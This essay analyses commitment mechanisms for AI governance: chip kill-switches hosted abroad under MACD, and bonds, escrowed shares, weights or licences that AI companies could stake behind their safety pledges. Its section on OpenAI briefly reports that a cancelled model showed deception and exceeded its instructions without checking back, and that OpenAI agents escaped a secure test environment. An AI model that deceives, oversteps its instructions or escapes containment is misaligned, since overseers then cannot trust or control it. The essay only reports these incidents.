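Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the stock of compute grows, and programming them to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would raise q, the chance that forfeiture follows detection, but it would also make false alarms far more dangerous. Even if such a system had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18 per cent. Automating the "continue" messages would be safer, since halted chips, unlike bombed ones, could presumably restart once the messages resumed.

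### Striking first and seizing data centres

MACD meets Schelling's condition for stability as long as both sides can always retaliate, because each then ends up with only its reserve. The danger is that a cheat could protect its own additions and keep 100 units while its rival keeps 10, as the last row of the table shows.

Forethought describes how a state might try to bring this about. It could secretly disable the switches in its own chips, fly troops in to defend its data centres and interfere with its rival's forces. It would be ready to destroy the rival's data centres as soon as the rival noticed. To prevent this, Forethought proposes banning the owner's military from anywhere near the host country. Mongolia's location would also make such an attempt harder, because American troops could reach it only by flying over Russia or China.

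Seizing the other side's data centres would be less tempting, provided that the staff would destroy the chips. In the terms used for Kaesong, S, the value of the plant to whoever takes it, would be close to zero. But technicians would have to wreck billions of dollars' worth of equipment within minutes, perhaps because of a rumour, and a surprise raid might stop them. The switches would also help, because China could not run captured American chips for long if they needed regular approval from the United States.

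In the plan, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 per cent. If MACD left only the reserves, the American share would be ten times the Chinese one. Forethought presents this larger lead as a reason for China not to retaliate against an American breach. It could also tempt an American government that cared more about its lead than its economy to make the deal collapse.

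A third power would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's data centres without China's help, and Forethought fears that China and Europe could carry out an intelligence explosion together.

### Using the switch for leverage

A leader who can halt half of another country's economy may want to use that power in an unrelated dispute. Kokotajlo says that countries should not be able to threaten each other's compute over a tariff they dislike. He relies on the prospect of retaliation to prevent this, since the other side could switch off the first side's chips in return.

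The arrangement deters destruction better than it deters smaller threats. A government could hold back its messages for an hour and blame a technical fault, or let one data centre shut down during trade talks. The other side would have to choose between retaliating and putting up with it, as Western governments did when their opponents used salami tactics. The side whose economy depended less on AI would have more leverage. Requiring each country to issue messages well in advance could reduce the problem, but a country that cheated could then use its chips for longer.

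### What the hosts would have to accept

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that if she were a Canadian citizen she might well protest. Kokotajlo replied that other countries could take Canada's place and that many would want to, in return for money, influence or part-ownership of the data centres. He said that Mongolia has no AI industry and may worry about being left out.

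Mongolia wants data centres. Inside Mongolia, a local news outlet, describes a preliminary 2026 agreement with the AI company Blaize and lists the country's attractions as renewable energy, a cool climate and its position between China and Russia. But the two parties have disclosed no investment, capacity or timetable, and powering most of America's new chips would be a far larger project.

A country may accept the buildings in return for money, but it would be harder to persuade it to let its neighbour's army cross the border whenever a deal between two other countries broke down. The host could also destroy or seize the chips itself. Kokotajlo regards this as a large concession to the host, and expects difficult negotiations over who may destroy what. He thinks the major powers probably need the right to destroy chips and that North Korea should not have it, but he admits that the talks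 could fail over this question.

Neither host would be as neutral as an escrow holder should be. Canada is an American ally, so China would have to trust it not to help the United States take the data centres while China was keeping its word.

### Disputes too small for destruction

Most disputes under the deal would be about research whose danger was unclear. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops AI that can learn continuously on the job but breaks some existing safety methods. The Chinese regulator thinks the work is acceptable, but the American government disagrees. The United States would probably not destroy China's chips over this, so it would fall back on tariffs, export controls or leaving China out of the next Olympics.

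MACD gives the parties no agreed step between these ordinary pressures and the destruction of most of their compute. Daley's proposal for graduated responses, fixed in advance, could fill some of the gap. A rival could use the switches to halt 5 per cent of the chips for a week while experts examined the disputed project. The parties would still need to agree who the experts were, how long they had, and what happened if they disagreed. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and the switches would not help if nobody noticed the mistake.

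### Building fewer chips instead

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories, and to let AI improve slowly through better software. A state that broke the deal would then have much less compute to exploit, and would need years to build more data centres. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that developers would have less compute for work on safer methods.

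Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with software, because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade people to destroy them. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, someone who had worked on it for months favoured heavy limits on compute and thought they might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A reader objected that a sufficiently efficient algorithm might produce superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case neither limiting nor destroying chips would be enough.

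### What engineers would still have to build

Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed report on the firmware it is running, which helps an outsider check that nobody has altered it. But MACD needs chips that respond to a foreign government's messages and that their owner cannot modify, even with years of physical access and the help of a well-funded intelligence service. Chip designers would have to build in these features from the start, and both governments would have to be satisfied that the chips contained no back door. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the switches might be vulnerable to hacking, which is one reason for placing the data centres abroad as well.

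Monitoring is closer to ready. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that the equipment for checking what data centres are doing would take one to two years to prepare. The plan's estimated initial cost is in the single-digit billions of dollars, and it would add an estimated 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. MIRI's study proposes monitoring the links into and out of a data centre, which would avoid the need for chips that both rivals trust. The equipment would cost an estimated less than 1 per cent of the cluster's cost. However, the study is based on three weeks of research, and the defences it describes would monitor the chips without being able to turn them off.

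## What AI companies could put at risk to back their promises

Companies own most of today's AI data centres, and several have promised to slow down or stop under certain conditions. They have staked almost nothing on keeping those promises. Yet a company should be easier to hold to a promise than a state, because a court can order it to pay.

### Promises without collateral

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that if a rival project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

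OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close the rival was to AGI, so an outsider could hardly have shown that OpenAI had broken the promise. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) mentions the clause together with a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI hoped would reduce the temptation to release something catastrophic for profit. The cap lowered G, the gain from breach, but not by much, since the first investors could still make up to 100 times their money. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, though.

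Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a broader promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Karnofsky notes that they agreed to have safety frameworks ready by the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a general retreat since then, and notes that companies that once prohibited most military work now pursue it.

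Anthropic had made a stricter promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

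Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One of these was protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admitted that this had not happened yet. Anthropic's fear corresponds to being the player in Gan's game that pauses alone and gets 0.6.

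The February policy retains some narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. These conditions are a sensible response to the fear of pausing alone. But Anthropic decides whether they apply, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors.

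According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up because he expected to want the wrong thing later. A commitment device is useful to a company that expects the same of itself, but the company can't use one and also keep its judgement free.

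Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. Dan Hendrycks, one of the originators of MAIM, also signed, and his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, promoted the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

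The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change and published its reasons the same day. The critics have a stronger case about the weakening itself. Anthropic withdrew the promise as its models approached the levels at which keeping it would have become expensive, and it faced no penalty beyond the criticism. In place of the promise, it now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. This raises p, the chance of detection, but does not change H, the loss after a breach.

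Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. Amodei still thinks a full pause is undesirable, because safe AI seems possible, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes this and objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international deal. The statement is also weak as a commitment because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot inspect.

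### A costly decision without a pledge

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. No known pledge with a penalty required it to give up the launch. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

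This is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, but it has other possible explanations. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them. Fortune had reported two days earlier that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, so another incident would have been especially embarrassing. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

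OpenAI can't recover whatever it lost by waiting. Outsiders learned something about how it weighed safety against revenue that month, but the delay adds no penalty if OpenAI releases the next model that falls short.

### What a company could pledge

A company could bind itself by putting several kinds of asset at risk. Nobody has yet set up such an arrangement for a frontier AI developer, so the entries below are possibilities.

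| Asset | Possible holder | What would forfeit it | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | A bank or a regulator | A finding by an auditor or court that the company broke its promise | Move the work to an affiliate that has posted nothing |
| Shares in escrow | An independent trustee | The same finding | Give executives new shares to replace the lost ones |
| Chips or cloud service | The supplier | A regulator's order to suspend service | Switch supplier or build its own data centres |
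| Model weights | A specialist escrow firm | The same finding, after which the firm releases the weights | Deposit an old model and keep the best one |
| Operating licence | A government agency | A breach of the licence conditions | Move abroad or lobby the government |

### Lessons from mine-reclamation bonds

Under the US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal company must post a bond before it can get a permit. The bond has to cover what the regulator would spend on restoring the land if the company did not. The company can recover up to 60 per cent once it has refilled and regraded the site and controlled the drainage, and the rest after plants have grown back and several years have passed.

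The arrangement fits the inequality unusually well. A company that walks away saves the cost of restoration, so G is roughly that cost. The company can't hide an open pit, and the regulator already has a claim on the money, so p and q are close to one. The bond therefore only has to match the cost of restoration.

Regulators have sometimes badly underestimated that cost. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. The bond amount did not include the cost of treating water polluted with acid and metals for years.

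Some states also let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up without posting collateral, which is called self-bonding. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in such guarantees outstanding. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million on Alpha's $411 million in guarantees. Arch and Peabody later replaced theirs with bonds from outside insurers, so the public avoided the worst outcome.

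The safety promises of AI companies resemble self-bonds, because only the company's own finances back them. A company running out of money and falling behind its rivals would have the strongest reason to cheat and the least to lose. It could also put the risky work in a separate firm. In 2007 Peabody moved some of its mines, and large obligations to retired miners, into a new company called Patriot Coal, which went bankrupt within five years. An AI bond would need to cover a company's affiliates and anyone who bought its models.

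Unlike a bond that pays to regrade a hillside, an AI bond would have to work mainly as a deterrent, because money cannot undo the release of a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### How large a bond would have to be

Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by breaking its promise. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and an 80 per cent chance of enforcement, as in the first hostage example, the bond has to be at least $5 billion / (0.5 × 0.8) = $12.5 billion.

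OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December. The bond would equal three months of that revenue. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, as The Next Web reported in November, so it would have to raise the money from investors. If they wanted a return of 10 per cent a year and the bond earned 4 per cent in safe securities, maintaining the bond would cost OpenAI $750 million a year. Anthropic could fund the bond more easily, having raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press.

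The $5 billion gain is the least reliable number in this calculation. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If a breach raised that value by only 1 per cent, shareholders would gain $17.5 billion and the bond would have to be about $44 billion. If it raised the value by 10 per cent, the bond would have to be more than $430 billion, which no AI company could post in cash. Cash bonds are therefore much better suited to limited promises, such as admitting auditors or delaying a release by a month, than to a promise to give up a lead.

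Existing penalties are far smaller. Under SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. At the same odds, the maximum fine would deter a breach worth up to $400,000. The developer may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### Shares, chips, weights and licences

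Shares would track a company's value better than cash. Suppose executives place half of their own shares with a trustee, and face a 40 per cent chance of losing them if the company breaks its promise. After a breach they would expect to keep 80 per cent of their holding on average, so they would gain from it only if it raised the share price by more than 25 per cent (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). That threshold is the same whether the company is worth a billion dollars or a trillion, which eases the power shift problem.

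The trustee should not cancel forfeited shares, because every other shareholder would then own a larger part of the company and profit from the breach. Giving the shares to a compensation fund would avoid this. The agreement would also have to stop executives from using derivatives to insure themselves against the loss.

A cloud supplier could cut off an AI company's computing power within minutes but might not want to. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also own stakes in it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Cutting off service would lose the supplier a large customer and damage its own investment. Google also builds competing models, so Anthropic could fear that Google would cut it off too quickly. Leaving the decision to a regulator would reduce both problems.

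Depositing model weights would resemble software escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a program's source code in case the vendor goes out of business. The company would keep its own copy, so if the holder released the weights, the company would lose only their secrecy. But the more dangerous the model, the less willing a responsible holder would be to publish it. The deposit would also become outdated quickly. Gangwar notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two further GPT-6 models in September alone. The deposit might be more useful as evidence, because the holder could test the model and compare the results with the company's claims.

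Losing an operating licence could cost a company more than any of these. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would lose about $137 million for each day of a suspension, so a three-month suspension would match the $12.5 billion bond without anyone setting aside cash. But the United States has no general licence for training or releasing advanced AI, so Congress would have to create one.

The closest precedent came on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order in the afternoon and took both models offline by that night, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the order did not specify the government's security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe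 releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

The episode suggests that a government can enforce such a penalty within hours. It also shows the danger of expropriation, since the government had apparently not accused Anthropic of breaking any promise. Desmarais recounts that earlier in the year the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to give the military unfettered access to its AI. A company might reasonably worry that a government holding its licence would use that licence against it in a similar dispute.

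A regulator may also hesitate to impose a penalty that would destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed after it was convicted of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. That same year, prosecutors chose to settle with KPMG, another large accounting firm, rather than take it to trial. Short suspensions would probably be easier to carry out than revoking an AI company's licence.

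### Directors and investors

Directors of an American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so investors might sue a board that pledged $12.5 billion without a good business reason. But courts give boards wide latitude, and directors could argue that a bond would win customers or head off stricter regulation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, which makes a pledge easier to defend but doesn't require one.

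Contract law may be a bigger obstacle. American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the loss a breach was likely to cause. A bond worth two and a half times the company's gain, payable to a holder that may have lost nothing, looks very much like such a penalty. Legislation could solve this by authorising the bond, as it does for mining bonds.

Shareholders would bear the loss of any forfeited cash, including those who bought shares long after the company made its promise. The executives who broke the promise might keep their jobs and bonuses. Shareholders can press the board to dismiss them, but may not want to if the breach has raised the total value of their shares by more than the bond was worth. Executives' own shares are a better hostage in this respect, because the people who make the decision would bear the loss.

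### Proving that a company crossed a threshold

A company that posts a bond must define what counts as a breach, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard this can be. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

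The threshold for automating AI research has caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. Its new policy then described the threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the progress of AI as a whole. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the second, according to its own account of its revisions (Anthropic, 2026). If billions of dollars had depended on the wording, lawyers would have argued about it for much longer.

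Suppose a company that keeps its word still faces a 10 per cent chance that an arbitrator will wrongly find a breach. A bond of $12.5 billion would then cost it $1.25 billion on average, and it might well refuse to post one. Simpler triggers would lower that risk. The company could forfeit the bond if it used more than a set number of FLOP to train a model, skipped an agreed test or turned an auditor away. These acts are easier to prove, but they are only loosely connected to danger, so a company could avoid all of them and still build something harmful.

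### Antitrust limits on joint pledges

A company that fears falling behind may accept a limit only if its rivals do too. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

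According to the suit, most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September. That day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

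The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, so a bond that one company posted with a regulator would seem safe from this complaint. The legal risk grows when companies' pledges depend on each other. If each of the four companies posted $12.5 billion, to be shared among the other three if it trained too fast, they would have a strong reason to trust each other. But the arrangement would also be much stronger evidence of an agreement than an essay and replies on social media.

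The companies could argue that slowing down protects the public, but American courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court replied that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin the work. That may be true of sharing test results, but assuming the same of a joint limit on training would be risky.

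If a law required every large developer to post a bond, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. It would also stop any of them from opting out, and deposit schemes worked much better in laboratory experiments when participants could not opt out. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September, so such a law looked unlikely at the time.

### What courts and regulators add

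A company and the holder of its bond can be subject to the same courts, unlike rival states. A judge can freeze a company's bank accounts, order it to hand over its records and punish executives who refuse. The company has no army, so it can't take its deposit back by force. Both p and q should therefore be higher than they would be between the United States and China.

Courts also protect the giver, because a company that has kept its promise can appeal against a wrongful forfeiture. The Syrian prince Demetrius could only plead with the Senate that was holding him.

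Appeals take time, however, so a company might profit from a breach for years before it had to pay. A standby letter of credit would shorten the wait, because the bank pays as soon as the holder presents an agreed document, such as an auditor's finding. The company then has to sue to get its money back. This makes enforcement more certain, but an honest company loses the use of its money while it contests a mistaken finding.

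These advantages last only while the company's own government wants the promise kept. If American officials believed that a Chinese lab was about to overtake the United States, they might waive the penalty or ask the company to do the forbidden work. A bond under American law could not stop them, so the limit on that work would depend on what the two governments themselves had put at risk.
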